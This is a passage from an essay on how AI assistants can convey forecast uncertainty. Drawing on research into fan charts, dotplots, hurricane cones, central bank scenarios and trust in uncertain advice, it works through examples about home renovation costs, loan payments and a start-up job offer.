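The evidence for this preference is solid and goes beyond the UN result. In *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues ran six experiments with forecasts of temperature and sea level. Across the experiments that offered a neutral or middle option, 45% of answers treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one. Even when asked which forecast was more likely to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide range, the logical answer. Yaniv and Foster also point out that a forecaster gets credit immediately for being informative, but for being accurate only when the truth is known.

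Applying these results to assistants requires a modest inference, because the experiments tested forecasts attributed to people and didn't train a model on anyone's ratings. Someone rating an estimate for a loft never sees the builder's bill, so they can reward a narrow range but can't penalize it for missing the actual cost. The main reason for doubt is Teigen and colleagues' flood experiment, where stating the probabilities made most people see the wide range as more certain than the narrow one. Raters who see "80%" beside a range might not mark it down for its width. A developer could easily test this by showing raters the same estimate at several widths, with and without probabilities.

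Løhre and colleagues suggest giving both a narrow and a wide range. For the loft, that would be "an even chance of £45,000 to £55,000, and a 90% chance of £37,000 to £63,000". They concede that this complicates the message. Four amounts are a lot for a homeowner who wants to know whether £65,000 is enough, so an assistant should probably give the wide range only to people who ask.

A better remedy is to train on quantities with known answers instead of ratings. In the online discussion of *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, one participant describes the difficulty of rewarding people for good ranges. Rewarding accuracy alone encourages very wide ranges, and it isn't obvious how much to reward narrowness. For a range with a fixed level, statisticians have a solution called the interval score. The penalty is the width of the range plus, if the answer falls outside, a multiple of the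 distance by which it misses:

penalty = width + 2 / (1 − level) × distance outside the range

At 80% the multiple is 10. Raising the upper end by £1,000 adds £1,000 to the penalty, but saves £10,000 if the bill is above the new upper end. That is worth doing when the chance of such a bill is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the assistant does best by leaving a 10% chance on each side, which makes an 80% range. The multiple is 4 for a 50% range and 20 for a 90% range, so a developer has to choose the level before training begins.

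## Choosing a chart

Suppose the homeowner borrows £50,000 for the loft at a variable interest rate and asks the assistant what the monthly payment might be over the next three years. The uncertainty grows with time, so the answer needs a different range for each date. Few people can follow a sentence with four or five ranges. A chart can show them all at once, but many readers misunderstand what the shading means.

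### Six charts of the same forecast

In the Bank of England working paper *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested six formats on 300 people recruited to represent the UK public and on 75 experts, including central bank staff, financial journalists and economics doctoral students. Each person saw five charts of invented inflation data, about three of them in these formats, and could earn a bonus for correct answers. Between 138 and 164 members of the public saw each format.

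The hardest question was how likely inflation was to be between two given values in the last forecast period. People could choose one of six probability bands, such as 50–74%, or answer that they couldn't tell or didn't know. The results below adjust for differences between the groups who saw different charts.

| Format | What it showed | Ease of reading (1–7), public | Probability correct, public | Probability correct, experts |
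|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | A single line | 5.2 | under 1% | 0% |
| Fan chart | A line with 70% and 90% bands | 4.4 | 50% | 80% |
| Dot plot | One dot for each of nine forecasters | 4.2 | under 1% | 0% |
| Range | A line between two 99% limits | 4.0 | 17% | 6% |
| Box plot | A box holding 50%, with "whiskers" out to 99% | 3.9 | 42% | 29% |
| Speedometer | A dial for each date, with probabilities printed on coloured zones | 3.5 | 42% | 65% |

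All six formats conveyed the central forecast about equally well. Depending on the format, between 74% and 86% of the public picked out the most likely value, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

The point forecast and the dot plot scored zero on this question because neither chart contains a probability to read. Nearly all the experts said they couldn't tell, but more than three quarters of the public gave a probability anyway. When McMahon and colleagues asked how much uncertainty the plain line showed, half of the public correctly said they couldn't tell, but the other half thought it showed little uncertainty. An assistant that draws a single line for the loan payments may therefore make many users too confident, even if it never claims to be sure.

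Dot plots, which the US Federal Reserve uses, confuse readers in a different way. The dots show how much forecasters disagree, but nine forecasters can all predict 3% while each is very unsure of it. Plotting ten answers from the same model could mislead users in the same way, because a tight cluster would make an uncertain outcome look predictable.

### Is the fan chart really the best?

McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts perform best overall, but the speedometer scored slightly higher on accuracy in their results. The accuracy score combines a question about the most likely value with the average of three questions about uncertainty. The speedometer led at all three weightings they tried: 0.67 to 0.66 when the first question counted for a quarter of the score, 0.73 to 0.71 when it counted for half, and 0.80 to 0.75 when it counted for three quarters. Gaps this small may be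 due to chance, so it seems fair to treat the two formats as tied on accuracy with the public.

The fan chart is the better choice when ease of reading also counts. Experts disliked the speedometer too, although they read it fairly accurately. Ease ratings are weak evidence of understanding, but they matter to a designer because people may skip a chart that looks hard to read. The speedometer also requires a separate dial for each date, so a three-year quarterly forecast would need twelve.

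The comparison with the range is less fair. The fan had bands at 70% and 90%, while the range marked only its 99% limits, so people asked about a narrower interval had to guess how the probability was spread inside. Only 6% of the experts answered correctly with the range, and only 29% with the box plot, which many of them must have used before. The experts probably did this badly because the question didn't suit these charts. A range drawn at 70% might have produced results much closer to the fan's.

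Half of the public answered wrongly even with the fan chart and a caption explaining both bands. Another question was whether the chart showed that inflation would "definitely" move in some direction or was only "most likely" to. With the fan, 68% of the public correctly chose "most likely", compared with 70% with the plain line, so the shading didn't stop people from treating the forecast as certain. It did help them see that values near the central forecast were more likely than values far from it, which 68% understood with the fan and 54% with the line.

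For a quantity that changes over time, the fan chart is still the best supported of the six charts. But an assistant shouldn't rely on users to read a probability from it. If the homeowner can afford £300 a month, a sentence beside the chart should give the chance that the monthly cost will exceed £300.

### When people mistake the shading for something else

The best-known chart of this kind outside economics is the hurricane "cone of uncertainty". The US National Hurricane Center draws a circle on a map around each forecast position of the storm's centre and joins the circles into a white cone. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues explain in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (2007) that the radius of each circle was the average error of forecasts made equally far ahead over the previous ten years. The Bank of England set the edges of its shaded area in much the same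 way before 1996. The storm's centre stays inside the cone about two-thirds of the time.

The cone shows only where the storm's centre might go. It doesn't show how big or strong the storm is, and every storm in a given year gets a cone of the same proportions. But many people in Florida thought it showed the area the storm would hit. Someone living just outside the cone could conclude they were safe, although hurricane-force winds can extend well beyond it and the centre leaves the cone a third of the time.

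Broad and colleagues drew on interviews with television meteorologists, newspaper articles, a survey of the public's response to Hurricane Charley and 962 public comments on the cone graphic. These sources are good evidence that people misread the cone, but they don't show how many did. The researchers also don't claim that the misreading changed who evacuated.

People keep misreading the cone even after years of seeing it. The *Final Literature Review Summary Report* cites a government assessment of Hurricane Matthew in 2016, which found that many members of the public and many of the weather service's own partners still saw the cone as the area of impact, fourteen years after it first appeared. The cone has also shrunk dramatically since 2003 because forecasts have improved, according to the Miami Herald's *Folks misunderstand hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty,’ study shows. Time for a change?*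 Anyone who reads it as the danger zone will think that storms now threaten fewer places.

A map probably invites this mistake, because a coloured shape on a map usually marks an area where something is happening. A fan chart of loan payments has pounds on one axis, so nobody will take it for a place. But the homeowner could think the widening bands mean that payments will swing more in the third year than in the first. This is another deterministic construal error, like reading a temperature interval as the day's high and low. The caption should say that the bands widen because payments further ahead are harder to predict.

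### Whether to draw a line through the middle

A thin black line along the centre of the cone marks the forecast track. A federal study of the 2004 hurricane season found that too many people had placed undue confidence in the track. Several television stations removed the line from their versions of the cone, and one meteorologist told Broad and colleagues that the line made the forecast look more certain than it was.

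*Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study* (Mulder, Williams and colleagues, 2023) recorded where 65 students looked while they read forecasts of sea-ice thickness and chose a ship for an icy strait. The forecasts were shown as fan charts, box plots and spaghetti plots, which draw a separate line for each run of a computer model. Each format appeared with and without a line for the median, the value with half of the probability on either side.

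When the chart had a median line, the students looked nearer to it, made best guesses closer to it, and chose a ship faster. But they kept looking at the line even when asked about the thickest possible ice, and they took longer to answer that question. The line didn't significantly change their estimates of the maximum thickness in this experiment, but in the team's larger 2020 study it led non-experts to underestimate the extremes.

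Mulder and colleagues therefore recommend a central line only where it helps to guide readers to a particular value. The assistant can tell from the question whether to include one. If the homeowner asks what they will probably pay, it should include the central line. If they ask whether they could get into difficulty, it would be better to leave that line out and draw a line across the chart at £300, to direct them to the relevant part of the fan.

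The students also misread the box plot. The top of the whisker was labelled in the key as the 90th percentile, so there was a 10% chance of thicker ice. Yet the students' "maximum possible" thickness was typically below that point. They read the fan chart's extremes better, possibly because they paid more attention to its key. On first seeing a fan chart, they looked at the key after 3.6 seconds and spent 17% of their time on it, compared with 7 seconds and 8% for the box plot. Perhaps they thought they already knew how box plots work. If so, an AI assistant should explain a familiar-looking chart in the answer itself, since readers may skip the key.

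### Dots that readers can count

Judging a probability from a shaded area is difficult. A quantile dotplot replaces the shading with dots that each stand for the same share of the probability, so the reader can count them instead. To draw one with 20 dots, a program divides the distribution into 20 slices of 5% each, puts a dot at the middle of each slice and stacks dots that fall close together. If two of the 20 dots for the loan payment are above £300, the chance of paying more than £300 is about 10%.

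Kay, Kola and colleagues developed these plots in *When (ish) is My Bus?* for phone apps that predict when a bus will arrive. They asked 541 people, most of them users of such an app, to use several displays to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. People's estimates were 1 to 3 percentage points more precise with 20 dots than with a smooth curve. The advantage disappeared with 100 dots, probably because people stopped counting and judged the area, as they did with the curve. People were also more confident with 20 dots, and it was the only display where their confidence tracked their accuracy, though weakly. Participants found the smooth curve more attractive.

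Another option is to animate the possible outcomes, showing them one at a time. For the loan, the screen might show £262, then £231, then £305. Kay and colleagues cite an experiment by Hullman and colleagues in which people estimated some probabilities more accurately from such animations than from error bars or a shaded shape. But getting a more precise estimate takes longer, because the reader has to watch more outcomes. That makes animation a poor fit for someone checking a phone at a bus stop, and probably for most people reading a chat answer.

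Reading a chart precisely is useful only if it improves decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) gave 408 people in the US one of ten displays and had them decide 40 times when to leave for a bus. In one version, people earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 per minute waiting at the stop. The researchers converted the coins to real money and compared the average earnings from each choice with the earnings from the best possible one.

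By the end, people with a 50-dot plot made choices worth 97% of the best possible, about 5 points more than people who saw only a predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent. Most of this advantage seems to have come from practice. Choices with the best displays improved by about 5 points over the 40 rounds, so they must have started roughly where people without any uncertainty information finished. Bus passengers get this practice because they use the same display every day and soon find out whether they caught the bus, but the homeowner will see the loan chart once and won't know for three years how it turned out.

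Fernandes and colleagues also tested plain sentences that gave the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later. A sentence with a 99% chance led to choices about as good on average as a 20-dot plot, though less consistent. A sentence with an 85% chance was hardly better than giving no uncertainty. A 60% version also did well, so some of these differences may be luck. But any single sentence suits only some readers, because someone going to a job interview needs a safer time than someone going to brunch. A dotplot lets each of them count dots to find a time that matches the risk they will accept.

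An app that shows everyone the same screen has good reason to use dots, but an assistant has less reason to, because it can ask what the trip is for and write a sentence that fits that purpose.

### Numbers help more than warnings

Statistical offices face the same choice when they publish economic growth figures, which they later revise. *Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão, Mitchell and Runge, 2019) reports an experiment from November 2018 in which more than 3,000 UK adults saw the official estimate that the economy had grown by 1.5% over the previous year. An updated version of the paper (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) reports a repeat with more than 4,000 people in August 2020, when the estimate was a fall of 21.7%. Each person saw only one version of the announcement, and about 500 people saw each version.

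A control group got the bare figure, in a text much like the official press release. Some groups got a warning in words, which could be as slight as "about 1.5%" instead of "1.5%" or could explain that the figure was likely to change. Other groups saw the probabilities, shown as a 60% interval with an explanation, a strip shaded in bands of 30%, or a bell curve shaded like a fan chart. In 2020 there was also a chart of past growth figures with intervals around them.

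One question asked for the chance that growth had really been between 1.2% and 1.8%. Past revisions implied about 30%, so the researchers could check whether people had the right amount of doubt. Most people understood that the figure was uncertain even when they saw it alone, but many badly misjudged how uncertain it was. The versions with numbers brought people's estimates closer to the record of past revisions than the verbal warnings did, without reducing trust in the statistical office.

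This is compatible with McMahon and colleagues' finding that half of the public saw little uncertainty in a plain line, because the questions were different. People can know that official figures are often wrong and still see nothing in a particular chart to suggest a large error. In both experiments, people who saw a figure on its own didn't have a good idea of how far off it could be.

An assistant that warns "these are only estimates" gives the homeowner roughly what the verbal groups got. The 2019 version of the study found intervals, shaded strips and bell curves all especially helpful, so which one an assistant uses may matter less than whether it includes the probabilities. However, people who knew more about the economy and trusted the statistical office made better use of the numbers.

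### When an assistant should draw a chart

None of these experiments put a chart inside a chat answer, where the surrounding text can explain it. A useful next test would compare the same answer with and without a chart. Until then, the evidence supports a fairly narrow use of charts, for quantities that change over time when the user needs to compare dates. The total cost of the loft and the planning question don't need a chart.

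The assistant also needs a real basis for the bands. It might calculate them from past errors in forecasting interest rates, as the Bank does for inflation. If the assistant has only guessed a range for the third year, smooth shading would give the guess the false precision that Bernanke complained about in the Bank's fan charts. The assistant should instead give the guess in words and call it rough.

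Suppose the loan is interest-only and the rate is now 6%, so the payment is £250 a month. Suppose also that the central forecast is for no change, and that past forecast errors imply a bell curve with a standard deviation of £20 after one year, £30 after two and £40 after three. To the nearest £5, the bands would be:

| Date | 50% band | 80% band | Chance of paying more than £300 |
|---|---|---|---|
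| In 1 year | £235 to £265 | £225 to £275 | under 1% |
| In 2 years | £230 to £270 | £210 to £290 | about 5% |
| In 3 years | £225 to £275 | £200 to £300 | about 10% |

The homeowner can pay up to £300 and is wondering whether to fix the interest rate, and for how long. A fan chart is useful here because it shows at a glance that the risk of going over £300 is negligible in the first year and grows later. The assistant should draw the two bands with a line across at £300, and put the main point above the chart: "Your payment is £250 now and will most likely stay near that, but there's about a 10% chance it will be over £300 in three years."

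The caption then has to explain the bands and prevent the most likely misreadings. It might read: "This chart shows what your monthly payment could be if you don't fix the rate. On any given date, there's a 50% chance that it will be in the dark band and an 80% chance that it will be somewhere in the shaded area. It could also fall outside the shaded area. The bands get wider because later payments are harder to predict."

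The sentence and the chart should appear together, just as a cost estimate should appear with its range. Kay and colleagues rejected a design that put the predicted arrival time at the edge of the screen, away from the probabilities, because users could read the time and ignore the rest.

If the homeowner asks only whether the payment could exceed £300 in three years, the assistant can answer in a sentence, without a chart. A smart speaker can't show a chart, so if the homeowner is using one and wants to compare dates, the assistant can give the risk for each: "almost none next year, about 5% the year after, and about 10% in three years."

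## Using scenarios

A fan chart can show the homeowner a 10% chance of paying more than £300 a month in three years, but not what would cause it. To explain the cause, the assistant needs a scenario, such as a jump in energy prices that raises inflation and leads the Bank of England to raise interest rates. The BIS found that central banks are increasingly adding scenarios to their fan charts. In April 2026 the Bank of England published three scenarios without a central forecast.

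### The April 2026 scenarios

In February the Bank had expected inflation to fall to about 2%. The conflict in the Middle East then made it very hard to predict how high energy prices would go, how long they would stay there, and how strong "second-round effects" would be. These effects occur when workers bargain for higher pay and firms raise prices because inflation has risen.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
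|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price in mid-2029 | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in mid-2028 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In scenario A, the Bank assumed that energy prices would follow the futures markets, where traders agree prices for later delivery. It also assumed that households would cut their spending by more than usual, which would make it harder for firms to raise prices.

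Two months later Taylor pointed out that the scenarios changed both assumptions at once. Three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects make nine combinations, but the Bank had published only the three in which both got worse together. Inflation in mid-2027 is 2.4 points higher in C than in B, and readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from energy and how much from wages.

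Taylor also plotted the six missing combinations of assumptions, which differed little from the published paths in the first year but more in the second and third. Taylor conceded that combining the assumptions might be unavoidable, because a large energy shock may itself set off the wage rises.

Taylor also repeated a warning from Charles Goodhart that people shown an odd number of scenarios may assume the middle one is the forecast. This mistake would have done little harm in April. Scenarios A and B were close together, and Taylor's reconstruction of a traditional forecast, with futures prices and the usual second-round effects, lay between them.

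Treating the three scenarios as equally likely would have been a bigger mistake. Options markets implied only about a 5% chance of energy prices higher than those in C. The average of the three scenarios for mid-2027 is 3.9% if they are weighted equally, but 3.2% if C gets a weight of 5% and A and B share the rest equally. The Bank gave readers no probabilities to help them choose between these figures.

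In July the Bank of England went back to a central projection, with a "milder" and an "adverse" scenario beside it. The projection combined futures prices with moderate second-round effects, much like Taylor's reconstruction. The new names probably help too, since few readers would mistake a scenario called "adverse" for the forecast. In November the Bank replaced the milder scenario with a "weaker demand" one that used the same energy prices as the central projection, which lets readers see the effect of weaker demand by itself.

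The Bank of England's November forecast of around 5% inflation in mid-2027 was closer to April's scenario C than to scenario B. That doesn't mean all of scenario C was coming true, because most of the expected rise came directly from energy prices and there was still little evidence of second-round effects. Judging by Taylor's chart, those effects would hardly show up in the inflation rate during the first year.

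### What scenarios can do that a fan chart can't

Scenarios show what could cause an outcome. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2018 briefing for US Federal Reserve policymakers. One exhibit gave a scenario for how a recession might start in the financial system, and another gave probabilities for economic growth without explaining them. Neither gave the probability of a recession that started in the financial system.

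Scenarios can also show what would change a forecaster's mind. In April, Bank staff estimated that in scenario C, interest rates might have to rise from 3.75% to about 5.25% by early 2027. A borrower could learn from this that expensive energy and rising wages would be signs of higher payments to come. In *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, Adrian (2026) recommends that central banks use scenarios to explain how their policy would respond to different conditions. Sweden's central bank publishes an interest-rate path with each of its scenarios.

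Scenarios are also useful when past forecast errors are a poor guide. A fan chart based on past errors widens only after a shock has appeared in the data. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios instead of a central forecast because it thought a single forecast would be falsely precise when US trade policy was so uncertain. An assistant has a similar problem when someone asks about retraining for a job that barely existed five years ago.

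But scenarios only help if the people who write them think of the right events. In December 2007, when the US recession began, Federal Reserve staff prepared seven alternatives to their main forecast, including a credit crunch. Adrian and colleagues found that the set still covered only part of the risk of a severe downturn.

### Who puts probabilities on scenarios

Private forecasting firms such as Oxford Economics and Moody's Analytics often assign probabilities to their scenarios, because clients want a single figure that accounts for the risks. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used judgement to assign theirs. In December 2007 they put the chance that the economy would shrink in 2008 at roughly 15%, while outside forecasters in a survey were much less concerned.

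Members of a central bank committee may disagree about the probabilities, which makes it harder to publish a single set. An assistant doesn't have to get a committee to agree. Its users are also more like a forecasting firm's clients, since they usually have a particular decision to make.

The staff method that helped the Bank choose its July scenarios can also give each scenario a weight. It adapts an approach by Adrian and colleagues. A forecaster puts a spread of possible outcomes around each scenario, and a program finds the weights that make the mixture of scenarios best match the reference distribution, which might come from a survey.

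Bank of England staff applied the method to the April scenarios after publication, using UK firms' expectations of inflation a year ahead as the reference (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026, *Making scenarios add up*). Scenario B received nearly two thirds of the weight, C one third and A almost none. With all three scenarios, the mixture covered 99% of the risks in each part of the distribution the staff examined. Without C, it covered 87–89%.

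The one-third weight on C is compatible with the 5% chance from the options markets because the two figures measure different things. The 5% is the chance that energy prices will be higher than those in C. The one third is the weight C needs for the mixture to match the firms' expectations, and firms may expect high inflation for reasons unrelated to oil. With two thirds of the weight on B and one third on C, average inflation in mid-2027 is 4.0%, compared with 3.2% when C gets 5%.

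The weights given to scenarios also depend on the reference used to set them. When Brignone and colleagues compared the interest-rate paths for the three scenarios with market prices, A and B together received three fifths of the weight and C two fifths. They note that policymakers may reasonably choose other weights. An assistant that puts 30% on a scenario should therefore say what has a 30% chance of happening and where the figure comes from.

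### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

and the result can't be higher than the probability of either event alone. Suppose energy prices have a 5% chance of rising above those in scenario C, and strong second-round effects would follow in 60% of those cases. The chance of both is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%.

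People often judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982 (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and the other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the break would follow. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

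The forecasters found the break easier to believe because the invasion gave them a reason for it. This is a problem for anyone who writes scenarios, because describing causes makes a scenario more persuasive as well as more informative.

People make this mistake less often when they estimate a number of people instead of a percentage. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake.

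Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election, and they thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. But the effect depends on how easy the outcome is to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about symptoms hard to imagine thought they were less likely to. An assistant that describes a company's collapse vividly and its survival in general terms may therefore make the collapse seem more likely, even if everything it says is true.

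Splitting an outcome into parts can have a similar effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students about the causes of death in the United States. The average estimate for natural causes as a whole was 58%. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. So if an assistant lists four ways in which a new job could go badly and only one in which it could go well, the user may come away too pessimistic.

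People also forget about possibilities that a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several of the main causes removed. That share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

Even when the probabilities add up to 100%, the named scenarios may get too much of the total and "something else" too little. A language model could well make the same mistake because it learned from human writing. A developer could check by asking the model for the total chance of losing a job and then, in a separate conversation, for the chance of losing it to each cause. If the parts add up to more than the total, the assistant shouldn't present either set of figures uncorrected.

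### How thin the direct evidence is

In most of these experiments, people had to estimate the probabilities themselves. If a forecaster states the probability beside the story, readers have less to guess, so the effects may be smaller.

Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) tested the combination in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers Varying in Numeracy*. In two studies, they gave members of the public forecasts, such as of a terrorist attack, with a stated likelihood and sometimes a written account of the evidence. Without the account, people at every level of numerical skill used the stated likelihood. With it, people who were good with numbers relied more on the likelihood, while people who were less skilled relied more on the account. Printing "5%" beside scenario C would therefore probably help some readers much more than others.

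There is even less direct evidence on central bank scenarios. No published experiment appears to have shown households a set of scenarios and measured what they understood. McMahon and colleagues left scenarios out of their comparison of formats. Nobody knows how many people mistook scenario B for the Bank's forecast, or whether anyone outside financial markets changed their plans because of scenario C. The case for scenarios is that they contain useful information, but it is unclear how much of it ordinary readers take in.

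### A scenario answer about a career

Suppose someone earns £45,000 in a steady job, and a start-up with enough cash for 18 months offers them £52,000. They ask an assistant where they might be in two years if they accept. A salary range would be a poor answer because the outcomes are so different. The assistant could write:

> "Out of 100 people in your position, I'd expect that in two years roughly 45 would still be working there after the company raised more money, 30 would have lost the job because the company closed or cut staff, 15 would have left by choice for another job, and 10 would be in some other situation, such as a changed role after a takeover. Of the 30 who lost the job, perhaps 10 would still be out of work six months later. These are rough judgements, because I don't have records for companies like this one. If the company secures new funding before you start, I'd raise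 the number still working there to about 60 and lower the number who lose the job to 15. Could you manage for six months without a salary?"

The outcomes don't overlap, and they add up to 100. Long unemployment is counted within the 30 people who lose the job, so the reader can see it is less likely than losing the job. The assistant also names one development that would change its estimate, which the person can ask about before accepting the offer. The 10% for other situations is the hardest figure to estimate, and the car experiment suggests it is more likely too low than too high.

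Each feature of the answer has some support, but the evidence comes from other settings:

| Feature | What researchers have tested | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each outcome | People use stated likelihoods, but those who are less good with numbers rely more on the story | That this works for a list of several outcomes |
| Counts out of 100 | Counts reduced the conjunction fallacy in the health survey question | That they do so for scenarios |
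| Outcomes described briefly and in similar detail | Added causes and easily imagined outcomes can raise judged probabilities | That similar detail makes the comparison fair |
| Losing the job as a single outcome | Splitting an outcome into parts raises the total people give it | That keeping it whole prevents this when the figures are printed |
| A share for "some other situation" | People make this share too small when they estimate it themselves | That printing a share corrects their view |
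| News that would change the estimate | None of these experiments tested this | That people will look for the news and act on it |

Using four outcomes also avoids having a middle one that people could mistake for the forecast, although Goodhart's warning about this is untested. If the person only wants to know how safe the new job is, the assistant can skip the list and answer in a sentence: "There's about a 30% chance that you'd lose the job within two years, mainly because the company has cash for only 18 months."

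## Keeping trust when a forecast or answer turns out wrong

Suppose the person takes the job at the start-up and loses it a year later. The assistant had given that a 30% chance, which may have been well calibrated, but the person could still decide never to ask it anything again. An assistant that had written "You'll be fine" might have been more persuasive at first but would have looked much worse afterwards. Central banks face the same choice with every forecast. Researchers have measured the downside of stating uncertainty before the outcome is known, and how much trust it preserves when the forecast turns out wrong.

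### The cost before any error

The clearest evidence that showing a forecast's uncertainty can make people follow it less closely comes from a laboratory game. In *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, Rholes and Petersen (2020) had people at a Canadian university forecast inflation in a simulated economy, alone or in groups of seven. Some saw no forecast from the simulated central bank, some saw a point forecast, and some saw the same point forecast inside a band that would contain inflation about 66% of the time. In the groups, players' forecasts came within 0.05 percentage points of the bank's point forecast 41% of the time without the band. With the band, they did so 34% of the time for the next period and 37% for the one after. Among people playing alone, the figure fell from 36% to about 24%.

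Players had an unusually good reason to follow the bank, because inflation in the game depended on their own forecasts. If most of a group adopted the bank's forecast, it tended to come true, unlike an estimate of a builder's bill.

The band also made players less sure of their own forecasts, which Rholes and Petersen count as a drawback. In the groups, players expected to be wrong by about 0.20 points after a point forecast and 0.33 points after a forecast with a band. But Rholes and Petersen calculate that a rational player would have expected an error of 1.13 points, so the band reduced overconfidence, which is what an assistant's user needs.

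A survey of ordinary households found less of a drawback. In *The Effects of Communicating Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations*, Kostyshyna and Petersen (2023) questioned 5,000 Canadians in April and May 2020. On average they expected inflation of 7–8%, when it was 1.9%. Some then learned the Bank of Canada's inflation target, its forecast, or the average forecast of professional economists, with or without a range. Each kind of information sharply lowered expectations, and adding a range didn't weaken the effect overall.

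The one exception was that people who saw a range around the professional forecast were about 6 percentage points less likely to adopt its central figure of 1.7%. Kostyshyna and Petersen suspect that many of them chose 2% instead, a rounder number also in the range. A range around the Bank of Canada's own forecast made people 5 points more likely to give a figure inside that range. The survey's immediate results mostly don't show that point forecasts anchor people more strongly, though McMahon and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do.

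A difference did appear six months later, when about two thirds of the respondents answered again. By then, only the forecasts without ranges still clearly affected the inflation rate people expected, lowering it by around 0.6 percentage points. The least educated respondents in particular seemed to retain more from forecasts without a range. A homeowner who asks about a loft in spring and borrows the money in autumn may likewise remember "£50,000" better than "£40,000 to £60,000". The assistant should still give the range, and repeat it when the homeowner comes back.

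### Which kinds of doubt people dislike

Anchoring measures whether people use a forecast, but not what they think of the forecaster. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five experiments on trust, using figures such as the unemployment count. Numerical ranges did little harm to trust, but explicit warnings in words, such as a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, did more harm. Words such as "about" and "estimated" were too weak for people to notice any uncertainty.

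A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that a warning without numbers lowered trust in the information more than a range did. Perhaps the warning leaves people to imagine how large the error could be, while a range can show that it is small. But the same study cites an experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number.

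Average results also hide disagreement between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a series of studies on environmental health risks in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Some users will probably think less of an assistant for giving a range, however well it words the answer.

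*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguishes an adviser's lack of confidence from uncertainty about the event. In 11 experiments, 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. They rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for saying one outcome was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of this research, people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". When choosing between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice included uncertainty.

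Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested whether people would use such advice. In all but one of their experiments, people were as likely or more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval than when it didn't.

An assistant that writes "I'm not sure, but maybe £50,000" therefore loses trust for being honest and tells the homeowner little. "There's an 80% chance it will cost between £40,000 and £60,000" is just as honest and should reduce trust less. Sometimes the doubt comes from the assistant's own lack of knowledge, such as not knowing a local rule. It could then say what it doesn't know and who does: "I don't know whether your street is in a conservation area, but the council's map will show you." These experiments didn't test that wording, but it at least gives the homeowner something to do.

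### The Bank of England's test of forecast errors

After comparing six charts in the first part of their paper, McMahon and colleagues followed people through a forecast error in the second. About 800 members of the UK public each completed two rounds, which gave 1,600 observations. In one place, the paper mistakenly calls these 1,600 participants.

Each round had four stages. The last column of the table gives the share of people whose own forecast for the final year was within half a percentage point of the central bank's.

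| Stage | What people learned | Share close to the bank's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | Twelve years of past inflation, with the bank's past forecasts | 65% |
| B | The bank's forecast for the next three years | 90% |
| C | Actual inflation in the first of those years | 65% |
| D | The bank's updated forecast for the other two | 84% |

At every stage, people forecast inflation for each remaining year and gave lower and upper bounds that they thought would "almost certainly" contain it. They earned more for accurate forecasts and for bounds that contained the outcome, with a larger reward for narrower bounds.

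In one round the bank's forecast was a plain line, and in the other it was a fan chart showing either 70% or 90% of the probability. A computer randomly chose the order of the rounds, the size of the bank's error (large or small) and its direction (too high or too low). McMahon and colleagues call an error "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the final year. For example, if the bank forecasts 3% for this year and 2% in two years' time, actual inflation of 4% this year would be unlucky and 2.5% would be lucky.

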